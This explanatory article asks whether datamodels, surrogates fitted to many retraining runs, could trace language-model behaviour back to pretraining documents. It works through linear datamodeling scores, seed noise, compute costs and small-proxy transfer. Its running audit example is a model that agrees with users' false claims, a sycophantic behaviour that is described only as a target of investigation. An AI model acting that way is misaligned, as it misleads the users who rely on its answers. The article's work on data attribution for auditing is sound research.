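# Can retraining-based surrogate models scale to language model pretraining?

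## What is a retraining-based surrogate model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in stages. In *pretraining*, a training algorithm adjusts the network's initially random parameters over a very large body of documents (web pages, books, program code) until it predicts the next piece of text well. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains the network further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' requests, which turns it into an assistant. Both stages shape the model's behaviour, but most of its training text is used in pretraining, and nobody has read more than a small fraction of that text.

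An auditor who finds that a language model agrees with any false claim a user makes may want to know whether something in the pretraining data caused this. A document's resemblance to the bad answers is only weak evidence that it did. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model on short abstracts and tested it on facts that the abstracts contain. When they removed the abstracts that state those facts outright and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts fell by only 12%. When they instead removed the abstracts that their attribution method selected, accuracy fell by 34%. Much of what the model learned about these facts evidently came from text that does not resemble the answers.

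The useful question is therefore whether the model would still do this if its training data had not included those documents. This question is *counterfactual*, meaning that it concerns a case that did not happen. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) gives a similar example, whether removing a data source would make a model more toxic. The direct way to find out is to train a new model on a *training subset*, the original data minus the suspect documents, and check whether its behavior changes. But each question requires a whole training run, and a set of n documents has 2ⁿ subsets.

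To build a *retraining-based surrogate*, one trains models on a limited number of varied subsets of the data, records what each model does, and fits a simple function that predicts the result from the choice of data. One can then use the function to answer many questions without training again. Engineers have long used this approach for slow computer simulations. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) applied it to training data and named the fitted function a datamodel. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) describes a datamodel as a function that takes a training set as input and predicts how a model trained on that set will behave.

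### Fitting a datamodel

The full training set S of n examples, the training procedure (architecture, optimiser, number of passes over the data) and the query x stay fixed throughout. The query is a single input on which someone wants to understand the model's behaviour. The quantity f(x; S′) is a number measured on the query after training on the subset S′ of S.

The datamodel does not read the examples. Its only input is the *inclusion vector* of S′, a list of n zeros and ones in which zᵢ = 1 if example i is in the subset and zᵢ = 0 if it is not. The usual form is linear:

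g(S′) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

Each coefficient θᵢ is the amount by which the presence of example i moves the predicted output. Given m subsets S₁, …, Sₘ and the outputs of the models trained on them, the fit chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (g(Sⱼ) − f(x; Sⱼ))² + λ (|θ₁| + … + |θₙ|)

The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which sets a coefficient to exactly zero unless a non-zero value lowers the error by more than it raises the penalty. The penalty is included because most training examples probably have no bearing on any one query. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

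Ilyas and colleagues go through the following steps.

1. They draw the subsets at random, all of the same size, a fraction α of the full set. In their main experiment α is one half.
2. They train a fresh model from scratch on each subset.
3. They measure the output of every model on every query. Measuring is cheap next to training, so one pool of models serves thousands of queries, each with its own datamodel.
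4. They set aside part of the results to choose λ and another part for the final test.
5. They fit the coefficients.
6. They compare the datamodel's predictions with the outputs of models trained on subsets that played no part in the fit.

In their image-classification experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used the *correct-class margin* as the output in step 3. This is the network's score for the right label minus its highest score for a wrong one. Recording only whether the model got the image right would have left no variation to fit on over 30% of the test images, because the models were either all right or all wrong on them. The margin can still vary on those images.

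A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The training set has four documents, A to D, and in the query a user makes a false claim. The output is a score that rises as the model becomes more likely to agree with the claim. Each run trains on half the documents, so six runs cover every possible pair.

| Documents in the run | Inclusion vector | Measured output | Datamodel's prediction |
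|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 1 0 0 | 5 | 5.5 |
| A, C | 1 0 1 0 | 5 | 4 |
| A, D | 1 0 0 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B, C | 0 1 1 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B, D | 0 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, D | 0 0 1 1 | −2 | −1.5 |

Without the penalty and without the constant θ₀, the best fit has coefficients of 4 for A, 1.5 for B, 0 for C and −1.5 for D. The value for A is easy to check, since the three runs with A average 4 and the three without it average 0. So A accounts for most of the agreement with false claims, B adds a little, C makes no difference, and D reduces it. To answer the auditor's question, we subtract the predicted score without A, which is 0, from the predicted score with all four documents, which is 4. The difference is A's coefficient. This answer is an extrapolation, because no run contained three or four documents. A penalty with λ = 1/3 shrinks the coefficients to 3.6, 1.1, 0 and −0.9.

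The fit misses two of the runs by a full point. With only six runs and no repeats, we can't tell whether A and C reinforce each other, which a linear function cannot represent, or whether those two runs came out high by chance and would be lower if repeated.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The evidence that this works comes mostly from small image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They trained 300,000 small networks, each for 24 passes over a random half of the training images. They then fitted a datamodel with 50,000 coefficients for each test image, holding back 50,000 of the runs to choose the penalty before a final fit on all of them. An unpenalised fit to all 300,000 runs made worse predictions for new subsets than a penalised fit to 10,000.

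To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the outputs. The datamodels' predictions correlated with these averages at above 0.99. Training a deep network is a long and highly non-linear computation, yet a weighted sum of zeros and ones reproduced its average result almost exactly. They acknowledge that they have very little justification for why such a simple model should work.

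However, that figure pools all test images with all the new subsets. Some images are easy for every network and others are hard, so a function that always predicted each image's average margin, whatever the subset, would probably correlate well too. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three randomly chosen images separately, and the linear relation held within each. This is reassuring, but it is much less evidence than the pooled figure is based on.

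The new subsets were random halves, like those used for the fit. An auditor wants to remove a particular set of documents and keep everything else, so a second test by Ilyas and colleagues is more relevant. They took test images, removed between 10 and 1,280 training images chosen by several rules, retrained 20 times for each removal, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed images' coefficients. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs.

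The size of the random subsets affects what a datamodel can find. For example, suppose the query is a picture of a plane against a blue sky, and the training set has hundreds of similar pictures. If every subset keeps nearly all the data, many planes remain in each one and the output hardly changes, so every plane gets a coefficient near zero even though together they matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes omit most of the planes at once, and the fit then divides the effect among them. Larger subsets work better for a query that depends on two or three unusual images, because in small subsets so many other images are also missing that the effect of those few is hard to detect. Ilyas and colleagues therefore fitted datamodels at several subset sizes (values of α). The same problem arises with web text, which is full of near-copies and documents that repeat the same idea. A coefficient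 of zero may mean that a document has no effect, or only that similar documents made up for its absence.

### The linear datamodeling score

Comparing surrogates requires a common measure, and the one that most researchers use is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues defined. It applies to any method that assigns a score to each training example, whether the scores come from retraining or from a cheaper estimate (TRAK, their own method, computes them from the gradients of a handful of models). Draw K new random subsets T₁, …, Tₖ. Train R models on each with different random seeds, and write f̄(x; T) for their average output on query x. Let g(T) be the sum of the scores of the examples in T. Then

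LDS(x) = ρ( [f̄(x; T₁), …, f̄(x; Tₖ)], [g(T₁), …, g(Tₖ)] )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It sorts the subsets by actual output and by predicted output and measures how far the two orders agree. A score of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The LDS of a method is the average over many queries. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves, five models on each, and 2,000 queries. K subsets with R seeds each come to K × R complete training runs, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) spells out, and those runs serve only to check a method, not to build it.

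In the invented example, suppose someone retrains the model on each pair five times and finds average outputs of 4.8 for AB, 5.1 for AC, 2.2 for AD, 0.9 for BC, 0.6 for BD and −1.8 for CD. (A real test would use new subsets, but four documents have no other pairs.) The datamodel's ranking differs from this one only in placing AB above AC. Those two subsets are each one place off, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35), or about 0.94.

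The LDS depends only on order, so doubling every coefficient would leave it unchanged. A surrogate can therefore score 1 and still be wrong by a factor of two about how much a document matters. The LDS is stricter than the pooled correlation in that it is computed separately for each query, so a surrogate gets no credit for predicting which queries are easy. An LDS isn't directly comparable to the 0.99 from CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues' method reached an LDS of about 0.36 on CIFAR-10, and Khaddaj and colleagues' best score on ImageNet, a larger image collection, was 0.21. They attribute such low values partly to weak estimation methods and partly to randomness in the retrained models.

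### Seed noise, and which model the answer is about

Train two networks on exactly the same data and they will still differ, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. Differences of this kind are *seed noise*. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of a single run as the expected output for that subset plus noise that averages to zero. Let ν be the variance of the noise divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. With R models per subset, the correlation one measures is then

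measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ν/R)

Even a perfect surrogate has a correlation below 1. Vary and colleagues estimated ν in three settings, and the last two columns show the maximum correlations calculated from their formula. These values are for ordinary correlation, and the maximums for rank correlation differ by at most about 0.02.

| Setting | Noise ratio ν | Ceiling, one model per subset | Ceiling, five models per subset |
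|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question-and-answer task (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The two language models look far less noisy than the image classifiers, but both started from an already pretrained network, which removed most of the randomness of training from scratch. The image classifiers were trained from scratch, as a model is in pretraining. The table doesn't show whether pretraining is as noisy as training on CIFAR-10, and it would be rash to assume that its noise is as low as the two language models'.

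Vary and colleagues also show how to correct the score by training two models per subset, which is enough to estimate the noise and divide it out. This reproduced the usual five-model scores with two to five times fewer training runs. Small changes to the data are still hard to measure because their effect is small relative to the noise. To measure how removing single training examples affects GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds and, for each seed, trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each lacked one example. That took 2,550 runs for 50 examples.

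Correcting the score removes noise from the measurement, but not from the particular model an auditor has. A datamodel predicts the average over seeds, so it describes a training procedure. Ilyas and colleagues state that their framework studies classes of models, not specific ones. At a noise ratio of 3.43, about three quarters of the variation between single runs comes from the seed. Park and colleagues point out that the training data cannot explain differences caused by the seed, since the data were the same.

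An audit may concern either the average model or one specific model. A developer deciding whether to drop a source from the next training run wants the average, because that run will have a new seed. An investigator explaining why one released model (the *target model*) did something harmful wants to know about that model. If ten runs on the same data would have produced the behaviour three times, the datamodel describes the average over all ten, even though the target model is one of the three. *MAGIC* (2025) uses the term "single-model" data attribution for predicting how this specific model, rather than a newly initialised one, would have behaved if trained on different data. With the starting parameters and data order held fixed, the output depends only on the data, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle. Averaging over fresh seeds makes a datamodel accurate, but it discards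 the information needed to predict one model's behaviour.

Pretraining differs from the CIFAR-10 setting in several ways besides the cost of the runs. The image classifiers went over each picture 24 times, whereas a pretraining run passes over most of its documents once or a few times, so the effect of any single document may be smaller and may depend more on when it appeared in training. A corpus has billions of documents where CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, and a datamodel in its original form needs a coefficient for every one of them. A behaviour such as deceiving a user also has no correct-class margin, so researchers must choose a number to represent it, perhaps the probability of a particular reply or the share of sampled answers that a grader flags. A rare behaviour will score zero in nearly every run, so its score will barely vary, as with the images that every network got right. The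 noise ratio is also impractical to measure directly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) judges it too expensive to train large language models repeatedly with different seeds, and proposes to estimate the noise from the last few saved checkpoints of a single run. That measures how much a score varies late in training, which need not match the difference between two runs that began from different random parameters.

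## What would it cost to fit one to a pretraining run?

The compute needed to fit a datamodel is mostly the compute for one training run multiplied by the number of runs. On CIFAR-10 both numbers are manageable. Ilyas and colleagues trained each network in 17 seconds on one A100, Nvidia's 2020 data-centre chip (GPU). Their 300,000 runs on random halves of the images therefore took about 1,400 chip-hours, or a little over a week on a machine with eight chips. They also trained networks on other subset sizes and a second dataset, for about four million networks in all. The regression took less compute, but they had to write their own software for it because the standard packages used too much memory or were too slow.

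Each training run costs many orders of magnitude more for a language model, and fitting the surrogate probably requires more runs too.

### The cost of one run

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation in a language model's training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns to predict, usually a little shorter than an English word. To predict each token, the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token.

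Converting operations into money requires the speed and price of a chip. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usually used in training. A reasonable assumption is that a well-organised run achieves 40% of that, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per H100-hour.

The calculations here use an H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, the level of an index of completed rentals in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same article gives a median advertised price of $3.53. One provider, Nebius, raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. H100 rents have risen by about 35% since January, based on the figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so cost estimates from 2025 are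 now somewhat low.

The rule is of little use for a frontier model, because developers rarely disclose the number of parameters or tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour would cost about $490 million. Epoch AI got the same figure when it replaced rent with electricity and the depreciation of purchased chips. It warns that its estimate of the hours is based largely on vague public statements by xAI. The estimate also covers all of Grok 4's training, so pretraining alone would have cost less.

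| Model | Tokens | H100-hours per run | Cost of one run at $2.74 an hour | 300,000 runs on half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 2.5 billion | 1.3 | $3.60 | $0.5 million |
| 1 billion parameters | 20 billion | 83 | $230 | $34 million |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 4,100 | $11,000 | $1.7 billion |
| 7 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 58,000 | $160,000 | $24 billion |
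| Grok 4 | not disclosed | 246 million (Epoch AI) | $670 million | $100 trillion |
| Closed frontier models of 2026 | not disclosed | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

Only the Grok 4 hours are a published estimate. The other figures are calculated from the rule. The first three rows assume 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. Developers usually train small models for release on far more text, so the table includes an extra row for 7 billion parameters. Very small models tend to use the chips less efficiently than the assumed 40%, so the estimate in the first row is probably too low.

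The 125-million-parameter run takes 78 minutes on an H100, more than 250 times as long as one CIFAR-10 network took on an older chip. Training Grok 4 took about 50 billion times as much chip time as that network. All 300,000 CIFAR-10 runs would cost less than $4,000, even at the H100's price. For Grok 4, the limit is hardware more than money. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. It would need about 2,800 years of continuous operation to complete 300,000 half-length runs of Grok 4.

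There appears to be no comparable public estimate for any particular closed model of 2026, and the trends give only a rough idea. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and projected that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold a year, which would take the cost of a frontier run from $490 million in July 2025 to about $1.7 billion a year later. However, *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) plots the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, and its cost is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Either growth has slowed or the database lacks the most expensive recent runs.

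Better chips will not close the gap soon. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows 49% a year. At that rate, a run of fixed size would become a thousand times cheaper in about 17 years. That helps people studying old models, but the computation used in frontier runs is growing fivefold a year.

### How many runs one document needs

Ilyas and colleagues used the 300,000 runs in the table for 50,000 images. The number of runs a pretraining corpus would need depends on how much one document changes the output, compared with how much the output varies for other reasons.

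Take m runs, each on a random half of the documents, and consider a single document. It is in about m/2 of the runs and missing from the other m/2. The simplest estimate of its effect is the average output of the runs with it minus the average output of the runs without it. Let s be the standard deviation of the output across runs. Some of this spread is seed noise, and the rest comes from which other documents each run happened to include. An average over m/2 runs has variance s² ÷ (m/2), or 2s²/m. The variance of the difference between two such averages is the sum of their variances, 4s²/m, and its square root is the standard error:

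standard error = 2s / √m

For an effect of size θ to stand z standard errors above zero, the number of runs has to be

m = (2zs / θ)²

An illustration, with invented numbers, returns to the model that agrees with users' false claims. The output is the share of test prompts on which the model agrees, and this share has a standard deviation of s = 0.01, one percentage point, across runs. (Researchers have measured the seed part of s for small language models in the DataDecide suite.) One document raises the share by 0.00001, or one reply in 100,000. That sounds negligible, but a thousand such documents would together raise it by a full percentage point. For a signal of two standard errors,

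m = (2 × 2 × 0.01 / 0.00001)² = 4,000² = 16 million runs

The square is what makes this so expensive. A document with a tenth of the effect needs a hundred times as many runs.

Two standard errors is also a weak threshold when there are a billion documents to choose from. Nearly 5% of the documents with no effect would pass it by chance, producing about 45 million false positives. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, the threshold has to be about 6.6 standard errors, which raises the number of runs needed in the example to more than 170 million.

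Smaller subsets don't help much. If each run includes a fraction α of the documents, the standard error is s / √(mα(1 − α)), which is lowest when α is one half. With smaller subsets one needs more runs, but each run is shorter, and the two changes nearly cancel. In the example, a document has to be in 8 million runs when α is one half and in at least 4 million however small the subsets are. (This assumes that s and θ stay the same. A document may have a larger effect in a smaller training set, which would reduce the number.)

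Training smaller models therefore reduces only part of the cost. Giving every document its own coefficient requires training on each document millions of times, whatever the size of the model. For a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, training a 125-million-parameter model on half of it costs about $1,400, and 16 million such runs would cost about $23 billion.

### What sparse regression saves

The difference between two averages is a crude estimate because it treats the effects of all the other documents as noise. Feldman and Zhang used it earlier to study memorisation in image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues proved that if each run trains on a random half of the data and the number of runs is unlimited, it gives the same coefficients as an unpenalised regression, apart from a constant factor. With a practical number of runs, it predicted model outputs significantly worse than their L1-penalised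 regression on every measure they tried.

A regression accounts for all the documents at once, so it can remove their effects from the spread. But an ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as documents, so a billion documents would require a billion runs. The L1 penalty avoids this when few documents matter. In the ideal case, with no noise and exactly k influential documents among n, sparse recovery requires roughly 2k ln(n/k) runs, which is about 28,000 for 1,000 influential documents in a billion. On a smaller scale, the successful penalised fit to 10,000 CIFAR-10 runs had only one run for every five coefficients.

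Seed noise limits the saving. Even if someone already knew the exact effect of every document but one and subtracted those effects from the outputs, seed noise with standard deviation σ would remain. The standard error for the last document's effect would still be 2σ/√m. No regression on these outputs can be expected to do better, since it has to estimate the other effects as well.

A regression can reduce the number of runs only by accounting for variance that doesn't come from the seed. According to the noise ratios that Vary and colleagues measured, the seed accounts for 77% of the variance for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 28% for GPT-2 small. The number of runs is proportional to the variance, so even a perfect regression would reduce it by 23% for the classifier and 72% for GPT-2 small. The 16 million runs in the illustration would fall to about 12 million or 4.5 million, respectively.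 Ilyas and colleagues make the same comparison for predictions by plotting the error of their datamodels against the number of runs, beside the error of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because of seed noise.

Sparse regression is very good at finding a few documents with large effects. If a document moved the agreement rate by 0.01, which is one standard deviation, its estimated effect would be two standard errors above zero after 16 runs and pass the stricter threshold after about 175. Sparse regression is little help when thousands of documents each make a behaviour slightly more likely.

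It is not yet known which of these cases is typical of language models. On CIFAR-10, the effects were fairly concentrated. Ilyas and colleagues took 300 test images and used datamodels to choose which training images to remove. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images, at most 0.5% of the training set, was enough to make the networks misclassify the test image on average. Park and colleagues' experiment with abstracts suggests that the sources of facts in text may be more spread out. A general disposition, such as agreeing with users, probably has even more sources.

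Ilyas and colleagues also suggest choosing later subsets based on earlier results, or using a first fit to pick out promising examples and a second fit for those alone. Either might save runs but, as they point out, picking examples and estimating their effects from the same runs can make the stated margins of error badly wrong, and an auditor depends on those margins. The limit of 2σ/√m also applies to these designs. Even if an auditor used every run to compare training with and without one suspect document, detecting an effect of 0.00001 with seed noise of 0.01 would still take 16 million runs.

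### The 2021 memorisation study

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) is the retraining study that came closest to pretraining at the level of single documents. It used about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection, it trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters from scratch, each for 60 passes over a random quarter of the documents. If documents average 500 tokens, one run would cost about $20 today and a set of 400 about $8,000.

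Zhang and colleagues mainly asked how much training on a document affects a model's predictions of that same document. They measured accuracy as the share of the document's tokens that the model's first guess gets right. Each of their 400 models trained on a random quarter of the data, so about 100 had trained on any given document and 300 had not. They call the difference between the two groups' average accuracies *counterfactual memorisation*. For a 1937 news item printed in capital letters it was 0.65, so training on the item raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. It was under 0.04 for a stock-market notice that existed in many nearly identical versions, because models that had missed one version had usually trained on others.

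Four hundred runs were enough for this purpose. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the documents by memorisation using two separate sets of models, the agreement between the rankings was already levelling off near 1 at 96 models per set. This is expected from the standard error, since an effect of 0.65 is 65,000 times the one in the illustration. Training for 60 passes also enlarges the effects. The models began to overfit at around the fifth pass, and memorisation kept growing with further passes. A pretraining run that goes through most documents once would produce much smaller effects.

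The same 400 models also gave estimates of how each document affects predictions of other texts, which is closer to what an auditor wants. For most held-out texts, however, the estimated effect of every training document was close to zero. The largest effects were between nearly identical texts, such as one news report stored under two web addresses, and moderate effects linked reports of the same event. An ordinary text search could have found many of the strong pairs. For estimated effects below 0.02, Zhang and colleagues saw no noticeable relation between the paired documents.

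A detection limit of about 0.02 is plausible on the arithmetic above. Comparing 100 models with 300 others gives a standard error of 0.115 times the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation were 0.03 for accuracy on a single text (Zhang and colleagues do not give the figure), the standard error would be about 0.0035. Among two million documents with no effect, the largest chance value would then be around five standard errors, or nearly 0.02. Lowering the limit from 0.02 to 0.00001 would take four million times as many runs, or 1.6 billion. Using an average over many prompts as the output would reduce this number, because such an average varies less between runs than accuracy on one text.

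Zhang and colleagues also studied articles generated by Grover, a news-generating model with 1.5 billion parameters. The strongest effects on these articles were about half as large as those on held-out news. The numbers measure how a training document changes a 112-million-parameter model's predictions of a Grover article. They do not explain why Grover generated the article, and Grover had trained on many documents outside the 2.1 million.

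The study did not produce a datamodel, because it did not fit a function to predict the outcomes of new subsets and then test it on them. Zhang and colleagues judged that step computationally infeasible for language models of their size, citing the 300,000 runs on CIFAR-10. If 300,000 runs were enough, it might cost a few million dollars at current prices for their 2.1 million documents. It would still be infeasible for a full pretraining corpus and a model of the size people use.

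### Reusing the same runs

Using the same runs to answer many questions can lower the cost per question. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues fitted 60,000 datamodels from one pool of runs, including those for the training images. Divided among 60,000 questions, the table's $34 million for a billion-parameter model comes to about $570 each, which is cheap for a safety investigation. For Grok 4, the cost would still be $1.7 billion per question.

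Sharing the runs among many questions doesn't make the answers more precise, either. An effect of 0.00001 needs 16 million runs whether the pool is used for one question or a million. An auditor also can't average the errors away by asking many similar questions. Ilyas and colleagues note that the errors are correlated, since a network that happens to do well on one picture of a dog will probably do well on other dogs too. If a chance pattern in the seeds makes a harmless document appear to influence the model's output on one prompt about false claims, it will tend to do the same on similar prompts.

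The pool is also tied to one training set and one training procedure. Developers change both between models, and each change requires a new pool. To answer questions that nobody thought of in advance, a developer has to keep the trained models as well as their recorded outputs, which takes about 4 petabytes for 300,000 models of 7 billion parameters. If the behaviour appears only after fine-tuning, the developer also has to fine-tune every model in the pool before measuring the behaviour. Reuse is therefore a good reason to build a pool once the runs are affordable, for instance when a developer maintains one small model and one corpus for years.

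Some workarounds reduce the compute per run, such as training a smaller model on the same data choices (a *proxy model*), restarting the original run from a saved checkpoint, or repeating only the fine-tuning. Treating documents as a group reduces the number of runs, since a thousand documents with an effect of 0.00001 each add up to 0.01, which 16 runs would be enough to detect at two standard errors. With merges of existing models, each additional "run" takes almost no compute. Gradient-based attribution, which estimates effects from the gradients of trained models, needs only a handful of training runs or none.

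## Do small models respond to training data as large ones do?

A surrogate fitted to runs of a 150-million-parameter model predicts what 150-million-parameter models do. Anyone who applies it to a larger target model assumes that both sizes respond to training data in the same way. Let p(D) be the proxy's output after training on data D, and t(D) the target's. The assumption is that for any two data choices A and B,

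if t(A) > t(B), then p(A) > p(B)

The assumption requires the proxy and the target to rank training recipes in the same order, but the differences between recipes need not be the same size. Suppose the proxy agrees with false claims on 10%, 12% and 13% of prompts after training on three recipes, and the target on 40%, 41% and 55%. The assumption holds because the order is the same, even though switching from the second recipe to the third raises the target's rate by 14 percentage points and the proxy's by only 1.

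If a small proxy model ranks data choices in the same order as the target model, an auditor can tell which of two sources matters more, because training without one source and training without the other are two data choices. The ranking alone doesn't show whether removing a source would have ended a behaviour or only made it slightly rarer. For that, the auditor needs at least a few training runs at the target's size to convert differences measured on the proxy into differences in the target.

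### Tests on very different data

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption by training language models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six came from ordinary sources: a general web mixture, arXiv papers, books, Wikipedia, Semantic Scholar articles and Markdown files. Selection algorithms picked the other four, including one made up of the examples expected to hurt performance most. The target model had 760 million parameters, the most their academic budget allowed, and the smallest proxy had about 40 million. They measured each model's loss (its average error in predicting text) on two sets of general text and four language tests, including HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the sensible ending of a passage, and the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

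The datasets that gave low losses were generally much the same for the target model and for a proxy trained with 175 times less computation. (The exact gap is uncertain because Khaddaj and colleagues give the proxy's size as 57 million parameters in their main text, but their appendix gives 82 million and a computation gap of 85 times for the same plot.) With 370 times less computation, agreement was still high on four of the six test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

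These results are encouraging, but they come from only ten datasets per test set. With ten points, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98, and one or two extreme datasets can account for much of the correlation. The datasets also differed about as much as training data can, and developers rarely have to choose between sources as different as Wikipedia and Markdown files.

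*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared recipes that developers might really choose between. It trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The recipes include well-known web corpora, mixtures of two corpora, and versions with stricter quality filters. Four are copies of the Dolma corpus that respectively omit its code, its maths and code, its Reddit posts, and its collection of instruction examples. The work took about 820,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $2.2 million at a rental price of $2.74 per hour.

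Magnusson and colleagues scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, they checked whether the recipe that scored higher with the small model also did better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds. Models of 150 million parameters, which take roughly 45 times less computation to train than the target, gave the correct order for about 240 pairs (80%) and reversed about 60. Guessing would order half the pairs correctly.

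The results behind this average vary widely by task. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, tiny models gave useful predictions with 100,000 times less computation than the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than guessing came from partly trained copies of the target itself.

Some of the errors come from random variation in the full-size model's training, not from the proxy. When Magnusson and colleagues retrained the 1-billion-parameter model on the same recipe with a new seed, the standard deviation of its accuracy on most tasks was up to 2 percentage points for some recipes. Averaging three seeds leaves a standard error of up to 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points, on the difference between two recipes. If two recipes are one point apart on such a task, their order is uncertain even at full size, and no proxy could be expected to predict it.

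A more elaborate method is to train several small models on each recipe, fit a curve of performance against computation, and extend the curve to the target model's size. This could in principle catch a recipe that is worse for small models but better for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none gave better decisions for the same computation than ranking the recipes at one small size. The curves of different recipes crossed often, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

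### Why small changes are harder to predict

An auditor usually compares the full corpus with the same corpus minus one forum, topic or cluster of documents. This is a much smaller change than replacing one corpus with another, and a small proxy model that ranks very different datasets well may rank similar ones badly.

Suppose the proxy's output equals the target's output plus an independent error. Let s be the standard deviation of the target's output across the data choices under comparison, and e the standard deviation of the error. The correlation between proxy and target is then

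correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

The following table uses an invented error of e = 0.02 for illustration, which is two percentage points if the output is a share of prompts. The last column assumes that outputs and errors are both normally distributed.

| Spread between data choices (s) | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.005 | 0.24 | 58% |
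| 0.001 | 0.05 | 52% |

The proxy is equally accurate in every row, but it looks excellent when the recipes differ by ten points and nearly useless when they differ by half a point. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different the datasets were.

In DataDecide, the proxy got 80% of pairs right. Under the same formula, that corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.81 and an error 0.7 times as large as the spread between the recipes. If an auditor's data choices were ten times closer together and the error stayed the same, the proxy would get about 54% of pairs right.

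*Signal and Noise* gives direct evidence that spread matters. Using the DataDecide models, it compared the spread between recipes' scores on each benchmark with the noise in those scores. The ratio of spread to noise predicted how often comparing small models identified the better recipe, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither spread nor noise alone predicted this.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, however, because it keeps the error fixed while the changes shrink. Seed noise stays about the same size, but part of the error comes from real differences in how small and large models respond to data, and that part should shrink along with the change. For example, a proxy that overstates the effect of removing a forum by half may also overstate the effect of removing a tenth of the forum by half, which is a much smaller absolute error.

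Averaging repeated runs reduces seed noise. With 64 proxy runs for each data choice, an error of 0.02 would fall to 0.0025, and the correlation in the third row would rise from 0.24 to 0.89. This is practical for a few dozen data choices and a small proxy. But more runs would not help if one of two similar sources had more effect on the small model and the other had more effect on the large one.

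Comparisons of whole corpora reveal little about that kind of disagreement, because almost any model will answer questions about Wikipedia passages better after training on Wikipedia than after training on Markdown files. It's much less obvious that a small and a large model would agree on which of two discussion forums contributed more to a habit of flattering users. Removing one source at a time would be a better test, but the 80% figure combines such cases with much larger changes.

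An auditor may also ask about something narrower than a benchmark average. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the proxy's losses on individual test items followed the target's for the great majority of HellaSwag items but for far fewer SQuAD items. A surrogate for one prompt may therefore transfer badly even if a surrogate for the average over many prompts transfers well.

### Tests with individual training examples

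The best evidence on small changes to the training data comes from image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues took four CIFAR-10 test images and removed training images at random, by estimated influence on the test image, by similarity to it, or from the same class. Most removals took out at most 10% of the training images. They trained eight networks of each size on every reduced set and averaged the results. Across these sets, the correct-class margins of a small network were nearly linearly related to those of a network with about 64 times as many parameters. Small and large image classifiers therefore respond similarly even to fairly modest removals, at least on these four images.

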